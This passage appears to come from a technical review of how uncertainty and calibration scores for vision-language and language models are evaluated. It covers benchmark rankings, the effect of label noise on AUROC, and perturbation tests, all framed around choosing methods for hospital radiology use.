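Entropy is by far the most consistent metric, ranking the models in nearly the same order on every dataset, but consistency alone does not make a metric good. Its ranking also follows accuracy less closely than the ranking by set size does. That would be an advantage if the part of the ranking not explained by accuracy reflected how well models recognise their errors.

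A model can have low entropy and still be wrong on most questions. On the visual mathematics questions, Gemma 3 27B had the lowest entropy of the 16 models, 0.137, and so ranked first, but it answered only 33.3% correctly. A model that puts 97% on one option and 3% on another has an entropy of about 0.135, so Gemma was close to certain on most questions. The conformal procedure, which uses labels, corrected for this overconfidence by giving Gemma sets that averaged 4.6 of the six options.

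The ranking by entropy largely follows model families. All three Gemma models are among the four with the lowest entropy, including Gemma 3 4B, which ranks twelfth in accuracy. How sharply a model concentrates its probabilities seems to depend consistently on how its developer trained it. Part of the pattern could also come from how the researchers obtained the probabilities, since they ran some models themselves and accessed others through an outside service.

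### Predicting accuracy without labels

*Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to try to identify the most accurate model for a new task without labelled answers. It scores each answer by the −log p of its least likely token, then ranks the models by their scores over all questions. Models with lower scores should be more accurate.

One study tested uncertainty-based ranking on nine benchmarks with 32 models from different series. The rank correlation with true accuracy averaged 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a ranking based on the models' accuracy on other benchmarks. It was above 0.9 for questions about charts, scanned documents and science diagrams, but 0.49 on MMMU. These averages use absolute values, so a correlation in the wrong direction would also have counted as a success.

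The method was less reliable when models had similar accuracy. Tu and colleagues repeated the test with 15 variants of one model, LLaVA. The correlation was 0.97 on TextVQA, where the variants' accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points, but only 0.29 on the science diagrams of AI2D, where accuracy differed by about four points. TRON's set sizes had the same weakness among the five open models.

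A hospital with thousands of unlabelled scans could use the uncertainty ranking to narrow down its choice of models without labelling any scans. But labelling a few may work just as well. In the paper's comparison, a ranking based on 50 labelled questions was better than the uncertainty ranking on two datasets, slightly worse on a third and clearly worse on MMMU. The labels would also give the hospital a rough estimate of each model's accuracy, which the uncertainty ranking does not.

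The method's success is evidence that average uncertainty tracks accuracy. Tu and colleagues want this, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the same kind of number to compare how well models' uncertainty identifies their errors. As with the Brier score, a more accurate model could rank higher even if it gave every answer the same confidence, which would not help users tell its errors from its correct answers.

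Tu and colleagues also warn that developers could exploit the method by training a model to rank highly despite poor performance. Making the model more confident would be enough, and Gemma's first place in the entropy ranking shows that a model can be given this advantage unintentionally.

### Stated confidence across types of model

Evaluators of closed models can often use only the confidence that a model states in words. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to reason step by step, answer, and give a confidence from 0% to 100%. Their main table covers ten models of three types: models tuned to follow instructions, models trained to reason in text, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that also use images in their reasoning.

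On MMMU-Pro, more accurate models had lower calibration errors, and the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE was 0.97. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, nine of the ten models had an average confidence between 86% and 97%, though their accuracy ranged from 39% to 70%. When models state nearly the same high confidence whatever their accuracy, ECE mostly measures how often they are wrong.

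The exception was o3, which answered 73.7% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.047. The text reasoning model o1 was almost as accurate, at 70.4%, but had an ECE of 0.245. The three-point gap in accuracy cannot account for the difference in ECE. MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with images, allows a closer comparison because all ten models had accuracies between 42.6% and 50.0%.

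| Model | Accuracy on MathVista | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49.9% | 0.466 |
| o4-mini | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.9% | 0.485 |

Accuracy varies so little that its rank correlation with ECE falls to about 0.35. But o3 and o4-mini still have the lowest errors and take the first two places in every part of the evaluation in that table. Over the seven parts, W for ECE is 0.74, and it is 0.50 without these two models, against a chance value of 0.14. The comparison at equal accuracy shows that the consistent ranking here reflects a real difference in calibration.

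The reason for the difference is less certain. Xuan and colleagues attribute it to reasoning with images, but the company that made both models has not published how it trained them, so some other part of the training could be responsible.

Xuan and colleagues also used IsoBench to give the models the same problems as images and as text, such as a function shown as a graph or written as an equation. The models' rankings by expected calibration error (ECE) were similar in the two formats, with a correlation of 0.83. But ECE was usually much higher with images. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, it was 0.200 with text and 0.431 with images.

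A model can also have a good ECE when its confidence depends only weakly on its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning and measured how much the distribution of its stated confidence changed. The distribution for the model's confidence in what it saw barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. In a version trained for better calibration, the share rose to between 70% and 79%. The training did not make confidence depend more on the reasoning, so a mistake in the reasoning might leave the stated confidence as high as before.

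*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues on philosophical grounds that calibration is the wrong standard for a model's statements of confidence. It proposes judging "I'm 95% sure" as we would a witness's testimony, by whether the confidence fits the reasons given and falls when contrary evidence appears. Both tests are useful additions, but a hospital that sets a threshold on stated confidence still needs to know how often answers above it are right.

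The multimodal rankings above stop at models from 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which evaluates the calibration of language models, includes some newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better calibrated than Claude Opus 4.5, with an ECE of 0.069 compared with 0.141. Their accuracy was similar, at 76.0% and 74.5%, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and had an ECE of 0.086. Its ECE varied by 0.019 between runs, so the results don't show whether it is less well calibrated than Opus 4.6.

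The benchmark leaves out questions that a model refuses to answer. Over three runs, both Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered all 600 questions, while GPT-5 Mini answered 527. If GPT-5 Mini refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong, its ECE of 0.091 was measured on an easier set of questions than the other three models' ECEs.

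## Benchmark studies that compare uncertainty scores

Seifi and colleagues compared twelve methods for scoring uncertainty on twelve open vision-language models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks and ran one of them twice, first asking for short answers and then for detailed ones. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

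### The best method depends on the length of the answer

The table gives the average AUROC of six of the methods. Kernel language entropy uses the same ten sampled answers as semantic entropy, but it measures how similar they are instead of sorting them into separate groups. It counts two answers as partly alike if one implies the other but not vice versa.

| Method | Model runs per answer | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
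|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy here means the highest entropy of any token in the answer, and it depends heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. The models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.1, where the top token gets almost all the probability, so the entropy is close to zero whether the answer is right or wrong. A second run at a temperature of 1, used only to compute the entropy, brought this metric's performance to within 0.01 of the best method on short answers.

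Semantic entropy works poorly on short answers because the samples are often identical. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, ten samples fell into 1.4 groups on average. Token entropy works poorly on long answers because any single token is a weak indicator of whether a paragraph is correct. Stated confidence did poorly throughout, and 81% of the confidences that the software could read were at the maximum.

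The benchmark that appears twice, MM-Vet, isolates the effect of length, because the questions and images are the same.

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Accuracy | Token entropy, temperature 1 | P(true) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Option number | 84.9% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MMMU | Option number | 45.8% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet | A few words | 55.4% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
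| FSVQA | One sentence | 68.7% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet, detailed | Several sentences | 54.6% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-Bench | Several sentences | 56.6% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

When the models had to give detailed answers to the MM-Vet questions, token entropy's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.57 and P(true)'s rose from 0.63 to 0.73, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. Seifi and colleagues also turned the multiple-choice questions into open questions with short answers, and the same methods still performed best. This is good evidence that answer length affects the methods' relative performance more than question format does.

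For the three methods in this table, Kendall's W across the six rows is about 0.13, slightly below the 0.17 expected by chance. Across the twelve models, with each model's results averaged over the benchmarks, W is about 0.7, compared with 0.08 expected by chance. Three methods are too few for a precise estimate, but their ranking is clearly much more consistent across models than across kinds of question.

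Model size also makes some difference. P(true)'s average AUROC rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, P(true) led by 0.76 to 0.72. Semantic methods therefore did better on long answers only for the small and medium models in the study.

### Methods, models and the answered share

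Seifi and colleagues conclude that AUROC depends mainly on the scoring method, because it ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models. However, the range across methods includes several weak methods, whereas each model's figure is an average over three of the best. Those three methods averaged 0.67, 0.71 and 0.74, a spread of 0.07, close to the 0.08 spread between models. A hospital that picks a poor method can get a much lower AUROC, but among the better methods, the choice of method matters about as much as the choice of model.

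The answered share at a risk of 20% depends far more on the model. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 across models, compared with 0.36 to 0.46 across the same three methods. Most of this reflects accuracy, which ranged from 48.0% to 70.7%. If the scores put every right answer ahead of every wrong one, then

largest answered share = accuracy / (1 − accepted risk),

up to a maximum of 1. At a risk of 20%, perfect scores would let the least accurate model answer 60% of the questions and the most accurate one 88%.

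| Answer length | Best answered share at 20% risk | Share with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| One sentence | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Long | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Seifi and colleagues conclude from these figures that no method is ready for safe deployment. This is a judgment, since they don't say what share of questions a method must be able to answer. But the test was lenient, because it allowed one accepted answer in five to be wrong and used the best threshold in hindsight. An error limit of 5% could only lower the shares. The average for short answers also combines very different benchmark results. Most methods could answer at least 90% of ScienceQA, but none could answer more than 20% of MMMU.

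Seifi and colleagues recalibrated the scores by converting them to error probabilities, but every method then had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than a constant prediction. The remaining problem is that some wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones, which a conversion that preserves the order of the scores can't fix.

Seifi and colleagues had more success with a combined rule that uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It also flags any question on which the model returns "unknown" when prompted to do so if unsure. The rule's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy, and it required about a quarter of the computation. But the share of questions answered rose only from 0.46 to 0.48, possibly because most of the extra flags fell on answers that were already too uncertain to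 accept. The researchers designed the rule from results on these same benchmarks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

### One threshold for every benchmark

For each model and method, Seifi and colleagues use one threshold across all benchmarks. They sampled up to 60 questions from each benchmark and chose the threshold that gave the most correct decisions on the combined sample. A decision is correct if it flags a wrong answer or accepts a right one.

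Kernel language entropy did best among the single methods, with 70.2% correct decisions on average. Accepting every answer would have given 61.0%, the models' average accuracy. On individual benchmarks, applying a threshold could give fewer correct decisions than accepting every answer. On ScienceQA, P(true) made 64.3% correct decisions, while accepting every answer would have given 84.9%. Only 15.1% of the answers were wrong, so P(true) must have flagged correct answers in at least a fifth of all cases. Its AUROC on this benchmark, 0.77, did not indicate the problem.

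On MMMU, where most answers were wrong, P(true) scored highest, at 66.6%. Semantic entropy and two related methods scored between 47.5% and 50.7%, below the 54.2% from flagging every answer.

The sample used to set the threshold included questions from every benchmark, so the test doesn't show how the threshold would perform on an unfamiliar one. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested this with 19 methods on text questions. They used 500 labelled answers to choose thresholds meant to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught among 1,000 other answers. The table gives the gap between the target and actual shares, averaged over all targets, for Llama-3 8B on TriviaQA.

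| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on other factual questions | Set on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(true) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Semantic entropy and P(true) do equally well when the threshold is set on the same kind of question, but P(true) does much worse when the threshold is set on mathematics questions. A gap of 0.255 could mean catching about 65% of the wrong answers when the aim was 90%. It could also mean catching more than intended and sending too many right answers to a radiologist. The average treats both errors alike, so a hospital could not tell from it which one to expect.

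### UMPIRE

Lau and colleagues start from a list of what a good score should do, and designed UMPIRE to meet it. The score should separate wrong answers from right ones. The error rate should also rise in proportion to the score, along a straight line:

P(wrong answer | score = s) ≈ β₀ + β₁s, with β₁ > 0.

Finally, users should be able to rescale the score to an approximate error probability without labelled answers. Lau and colleagues also prefer scores that work for any kind of input, account for the whole input, and need little computation.

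UMPIRE samples k answers to a question and combines their spread in meaning, U, with the model's doubt about each of them, Q:

UMPIRE score = U + αQ,

U = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI),

Q = (1/k) Σ (1 − pᵢ).

Each row of Φ is the model's internal representation of one answer. The determinant, det, measures the volume these representations span, which is small if the answers mean nearly the same thing. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The model gives answer i probability pᵢ, so Q estimates how often two sampled answers would differ in wording. The weight α puts U and Q on a similar scale, and users can set it using unlabelled questions.

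Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE on five sets of questions about images, two about audio and one about video, with one model for each medium. To measure proportionality, they binned the answers by score and calculated the correlation between score and error rate across the bins.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation of score and error rate | ECE after rescaling without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.075 |
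| EigenScore | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.232 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.214 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.095 |

UMPIRE's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 on the image sets. It was 0.90 and 0.81 on the audio sets and 0.81 on video. UMPIRE scored only slightly higher than EigenScore, which also measures how far apart the answers' internal representations are. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, UMPIRE's AUROC was 0.80 and EigenScore's was 0.79.

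The advantage in proportionality is larger, but a high correlation does not make a score useful. A hospital deciding which scans to check also needs to know how steeply the error rate rises across the bins. If the rate rose in a straight line from 20% in the lowest bin to 21% in the highest, the correlation would be 1, but the score would hardly help the hospital choose.

Much of UMPIRE's advantage in ECE also disappears when labels are available. When Lau and colleagues used labels for a fifth of each image set to convert the scores to probabilities, UMPIRE's ECE fell to 0.029 and the best competing method's fell to 0.036. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans therefore has less reason to prefer UMPIRE than one with no labels.

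When Lau and colleagues removed the image and kept the answers fixed, UMPIRE's AUROC fell, while EigenScore's barely changed. EigenScore still benefits from the image indirectly, because the model used it to generate the answers, but it doesn't measure whether those answers match the image.

The AUROC ranking of these four methods is very consistent across the eight datasets, with a W above 0.9. The main comparison used mostly short answers and only sampling-based methods, so it left out the differences that changed the order in the results of Seifi and colleagues. A length-adjusted version of UMPIRE still led on two sets of problems that required long written reasoning.

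### How well rankings transfer in text models

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, measured how stable such rankings are. They ranked 46 scoring methods by AUROC for every combination of three older language models and four text datasets. The datasets test for different failures: statements that a supplied document does not support, wrong short answers, long answers with too little factual support, and answers about things that do not exist.

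| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs of methods in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different datasets | 0.09 to 0.13 | 55% to 57% |
| Different models, questions about non-existent things | 0.30 | 65% |
| Different models, statements about a supplied document | 0.34 | 67% |
| Different models, short factual answers | 0.66 | 83% |
| Different models, long factual answers | 0.71 | 86% |

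A ranking from one dataset predicts which of two methods will do better on another dataset only slightly better than chance. Many of the 46 methods are close variants, so small random differences in AUROC can reorder them and lower τ. But this noise would also lower agreement between models, which is much higher on two of the datasets, so the kind of question must account for a large part of the change in ranking.

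A method that catches wrong dates may really be bad at catching invented animals, so the low agreement across datasets isn't evidence against AUROC. But anyone choosing a method should test it on the kind of question they expect. If a hospital has no time to repeat the comparison for every model, results from another model on similar questions will probably help more than results from its own model on different questions.

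The bottom of the ranking was more stable. Two methods that measure how unusual an answer's internal representation is, compared with a reference set, were among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations. So a benchmark can help a hospital rule out methods even if it can't identify the best one.

### Random errors in the correctness labels

All these comparisons depend on correctness labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens to AUROC when some labels are wrong. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, once we know whether an answer is really right, their result simplifies to

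measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1).

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Two scoring methods applied to the same answers share a and b, so both AUROCs move towards 0.5 and their expected order stays the same. In a small sample, the order can still reverse by chance.

Two models give different answers, so their values of a and b can differ even if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of answers at random, and three models all have a true AUROC of 0.85.

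| Accuracy of the model | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Random label errors do little harm to a comparison of scoring methods on one model's answers, but they can distort a comparison of models. The most accurate model makes so few errors that most of its answers labelled wrong are actually right, so it appears worst at detecting its errors. If the same model is the most accurate on every dataset, this false ranking will be consistent across datasets.

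### Errors that depend on the length of the answer

Labelling errors that are related to the score can also change the ranking of scoring methods. Suppose a model writes 100 short reports and 100 long ones, and 70 of each are right. The labelling rule marks every wrong report as wrong, but it also marks half of the right long reports as wrong because they contain extra words. It therefore labels 105 reports right, 35 of them long, and 95 wrong, 65 of them long.

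Someone now proposes report length as an uncertainty score. Long and short reports are correct equally often, so the true AUROC of length is 0.50, but with these labels it gets 0.68. A useful score that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.75 gets only 0.66. Length therefore ranks above the useful score, and will do so on every dataset with similar reports and the same labeling rule.

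Some rules for labelling answers as right or wrong can mark a correct answer wrong because it is long. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how many words an answer and a reference share in the same order, and its most common version penalises extra words. If the reference is "pneumonia", the answer "pneumonia" scores 1, but "the scan shows pneumonia in the left lung" scores 0.22. Researchers often count answers below 0.5 as wrong.

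Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scoring methods on four language models and four sets of text questions, varying only the rule for deciding which answers were correct. The seven rules they used included word overlap, similarity of meaning measured by a neural network, and a language model's judgment. They also collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. The language-model judgments agreed most closely with the human ratings.

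The ranking of scoring methods changed with the rule used to judge answers. Counting the words or characters in an answer did about as well as some real uncertainty scores under rules based on word overlap or similarity, but came last when language models were the judges. The probability of the whole answer also benefited from the biased overlap and similarity rules, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens and so tends to fall as an answer gets longer.

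In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing the rule for judging answers correct. They counted how often each of 14 scoring methods ranked in the top three on text questions. As a reference, they averaged the results from several language-model judges. They then chose whichever correctness rule made a given method look best.

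| Scoring method | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Average token probability (perplexity) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |

This is a deliberate worst case, but it shows that whether a method appears to be among the best can depend on a choice many papers treat as a detail. Some rules don't work at all on these datasets. Common implementations of BLEU, another measure of word overlap, return zero if either answer has fewer than four words, and most reference answers in these datasets have one or two.

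The two studies differ on how well answer length performs under better labels. It ranked last with the judges used by Santilli and colleagues, but it reached the top three in 31% of the comparisons by Ielanskyi and colleagues, more often than ordinary semantic entropy. The results may differ because Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less variation in length. The judges used by Ielanskyi and colleagues may also have had their own length bias.

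Longer answers can also be a real warning sign of unsupported statements. In a dataset that Agnimo and colleagues used, human annotators had marked statements that a supplied document did not support. For Llama-2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained such a statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Using token count to detect these answers gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of any of the 46 scoring methods. Within each fifth, token count did little better than guessing.

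### What carries over to answers about images

These studies of labelling errors use only text, but the argument about AUROC applies to any answers that get a right-or-wrong label. It matters little for multiple-choice questions about images, where the label only requires matching an option, but much more for descriptions and reports.

In the study by Seifi and colleagues, GPT-4o judged each answer using the question and the reference answer, but not the image. If a report correctly mentions a pacemaker that the reference leaves out, the judge can't check whether the pacemaker is there. Longer reports contain more such details, so the judge's errors could well depend on length. Seifi and colleagues also cut answers off at 170 tokens, a limit that the Qwen3-VL models reached on almost all the long-answer questions. The judge may have marked some of these answers wrong because they were incomplete.

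A longer report is also more likely to actually contain an error. If each of ten claims has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Part of the AUROC of a score that rises with length would then reflect a real difference in error rates, but length would not help a radiologist judge which of two ten-claim reports is more likely to be wrong.

None of this shows that the ranking by Seifi and colleagues is wrong for long answers. They test all the methods against the same labels, and token entropy's fall from 0.74 to 0.57 on the MM-Vet questions is too large to be explained by a few mistakes by the judge. Such mistakes could, however, explain the gap of 0.02 between kernel language entropy and P(true) on long answers. A judge that rejects acceptable answers to ambiguous questions would favour kernel language entropy, because the sampled answers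 to such questions vary more.

### Proposed remedies

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, but only after checking them against human ratings on the same task. They also warn against using the same model both as the judge and in a scoring method, because the judge and the method may then make the same mistakes.

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges with different models and prompts, calculating the AUROC separately for each, and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04 in some tests. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten added little. The difference between two methods may vary less, since each judge labels the same answers for both, but leads of 0.01 or 0.02 from a single judge deserve caution. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

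A stronger remedy is to use tasks that software can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests and texts that had to meet set conditions, such as a required structure. Questions about counts or measurements in computer-generated images could serve the same purpose, though they would not test the judgments a radiologist makes.

Some benchmark studies test whether uncertainty scores rise when a question is unanswerable or when the words of a supplied text are shuffled. These tests don't need correctness labels, but they assume that the change makes an error more likely. If the shuffled words are irrelevant to the question, a good score should stay the same.

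Ielanskyi and colleagues summarise many tests with Elo ratings, treating each test as a game between two scoring methods. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated method will win the next game. The ratings for separate tasks are more useful than the overall rating, because the methods ranked differently on answering questions, writing code and detecting shuffled text. A hospital that chose the method with the highest overall rating could get one that does well mainly on tasks the hospital will never need.

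A hospital running its own comparison can include report length as a competing score and calculate AUROC separately for reports of similar length. It can also have radiologists check a random sample of the judge's labels, with enough reports at both high and low uncertainty. If the judge's labels mark correct reports as wrong more often when an uncertainty score is high, they inflate that score's AUROC, and the hospital should use the radiologists' labels instead.

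## Experiments that change the image or the question

An experimenter can damage the image or wording of a single question and see whether a model's uncertainty score changes, whereas a benchmark compares the model's scores on different questions. If blurring scans makes a model's answers less accurate, a valid uncertainty score should be higher on the blurred scans. Ranking models can't test this, because their order can stay the same even if none of their scores respond to the blur.

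Calibration determines how large the change should be. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if blur lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, average confidence should also fall by 30 percentage points. For any model,

ECE ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|.

A model whose confidence still averages 90% therefore has an ECE of at least 0.30 on the blurred scans. Its AUROC on those scans could still be high, but a confidence threshold the hospital chose using clear scans could let most of the new errors through.

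As with shuffled text, the test works only if damaging the image makes errors more likely. It also needs undamaged images for comparison, because an uncertainty score that is high for every image would seem correct on the damaged ones.

### Clinical questions and accuracy

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scoring methods on 12 vision-language models, two trained for medicine. The test used 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight image types: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, histopathology (tissue samples), microscopy, retinal photographs, and skin photographs. The models answered 34% to 47% of the questions correctly.

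Label probability, which uses −log p of the chosen option's letter, was the best method for separating right answers from wrong ones. It came first or statistically tied for first on 11 of the 12 models, but its calibration was often poor.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of label probability | ECE of label probability | Lowest ECE of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.0% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
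| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.0% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| MedGemma 27B | 39.3% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Molmo 72B | 35.2% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Molmo 7B | 33.9% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The ECE figures depend partly on how Fazla and colleagues converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1. They divided it by roughly the largest value it reached for that model. If that value was 2, an option with a probability of 50%, whose −log p is 0.69, would get an uncertainty of about 0.35 and so count as 65% confidence. The rescaled score can therefore be badly calibrated even if the probability is not.

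For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the most accurate model, the quality of the scores closely tracked accuracy across image types. MRI had the highest accuracy, 69%, and the best scores. Endoscopy and histopathology had the lowest accuracy, 34% and 32%, and the worst scores, with an ECE of about 0.40 and AUROCs of about 0.60 at most. In a hospital, the scores would therefore be least useful for the image types on which the model makes the most errors.

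The link between accuracy and AUROC is common but not universal. Across the eight types of image, their correlation was at least 0.5 in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method. But it was only 0.06 for MedGemma 4B with semantic entropy and −0.50 for Molmo 7B with label probability. Each correlation is based on just eight points. In these two cases the overall AUROC was close to 0.50, so the score was already near chance and could not get much worse on the harder images.

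Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions probably explain part of the link. If a model knows some of the answers, guesses among four options on the rest, and has an uncertainty score that perfectly separates the two groups, its AUROC would be 0.93 at 69% accuracy but only 0.65 at 32%. At the lower accuracy, most of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which no score could distinguish from unlucky ones. The format can therefore account for much of the low AUROC in histopathology, but not for the ECE of 0.40, because a well-calibrated score would be about 25% for a guess among four options.

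### Removing the right answer

Fazla and colleagues then changed the questions in two ways. When they added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points and ECE usually changed little. When they replaced the right answer with that option, making it the correct choice, accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points. The table shows how semantic entropy changed in the second case, on the scale from 0 to 100.

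| Model | Accuracy before and after | Change in average uncertainty | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.0% and 31.4% | +10.3 | 0.26 and 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.0% and 30.7% | +0.7 | 0.40 and 0.51 |
| MedGemma 27B | 39.3% and 11.7% | +6.5 | 0.35 and 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.2% and 9.5% | −1.6 | 0.33 and 0.66 |
| Molmo 7B | 33.9% and 1.6% | −3.6 | 0.44 and 0.80 |

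Average uncertainty fell in about 40 of the 96 combinations of model and method, and it never rose by as much as accuracy dropped. Semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-VL 72B came closest to the right response.

Removing the correct answer from the options can lower a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives pneumonia, the correct answer, 70%, fluid 25%, and two other options 5% between them. If the experimenter replaces pneumonia with a new option and the model assigns no probability to it, the other three options share the full 100% in the same proportions as before. Fluid then gets 25/30, or 83%, so the model is more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right one.

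This experiment shows that the scores rarely indicate when a list of options is incomplete. This matters to a hospital whose model chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses, because some patients will have a disease that isn't on the list. The experiment doesn't change the image, so it can't show whether a score changes when a scan is bad.

### Predicting which answers will change

Uncertainty on the original question helped predict which right answers would become wrong. When Fazla and colleagues added the extra option, label probability predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini, and the range over all 12 models was 0.67 to 0.87. When they removed the right answer, the AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and 0.63 for GPT-4.1 mini, and the range was 0.58 to 0.77.

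These results are compatible with the scores' failure to respond to changed inputs. A score can be higher for fragile answers than for stable ones and still stay the same when the question changes. The hospital could use such a score to find answers that deserve a second look, but not to detect problems with the input.

Not every method worked. For MedGemma 27B, −log p of the least likely token had an AUROC of 0.35 when the right answer was missing, so answers with lower uncertainty were more likely to change. Fazla and colleagues do not consider the signal reliable enough to predict individual changes. Their figures cover only answers that were right at first, which a hospital can't identify in advance. Instead of predicting changes, a hospital could run the model once more on each question with the extra option and see whether the answer changes.

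### Blurred and partly hidden images

VLM-UQBench tests damage to both the image and the question. Wang and colleagues selected 600 VizWiz photographs with questions: 150 clean pairs, 150 with poor images, 150 with poor questions, and 150 in which the image and question don't fit together. They also wrote software to make 16 artificial changes, eight to the image, five to the question and three to the match between them. They tested nine scoring methods on four models, all now old.

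A test on the real photographs measured how well each score separated poor inputs from clean ones, whether or not the answers were right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen-VL but only 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. P(true) had an AUROC of 0.27 for Qwen-VL, so it usually gave a poor photograph lower uncertainty than a clean one.

For the artificial changes, Wang and colleagues introduced two metrics. The uncertainty reflection rate is the share of questions on which the score rises after the change:

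reflection rate = number of questions with a higher score after the change / number of questions.

The hallucination consistency coefficient is the correlation between the size of the rise and whether the model hallucinates on the changed input.

A score can do well on one metric and very badly on the other. Suppose blur turns 20 of 100 right answers wrong. If the score rises by 0.10 on the 80 answers that stay right and doesn't change on the 20 that become wrong, its reflection rate is 0.80 but its consistency coefficient is −1. The hospital would check the wrong scans if it relied on this score, even though the score responds to blur.

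The reflection rates varied widely between datasets, models and types of change. On computer-generated scenes, blur caused Qwen-VL to give wrong answers to 64.7% of the questions about an object's color, size, material or shape that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 25.3% for GPT-4o mini and 12.7% for LLaVA. But the consistency coefficient for blur was low for all three models. The scores tracked errors better for less harmful changes, such as typos.

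The methods responded most reliably when Wang and colleagues rewrote a question as a matter of opinion, for example asking whether a flower's color looks beautiful instead of what color it is. This is weak evidence that the scores work, because the new question has a different answer and the model's uncertainty should change even if it understands both questions perfectly.

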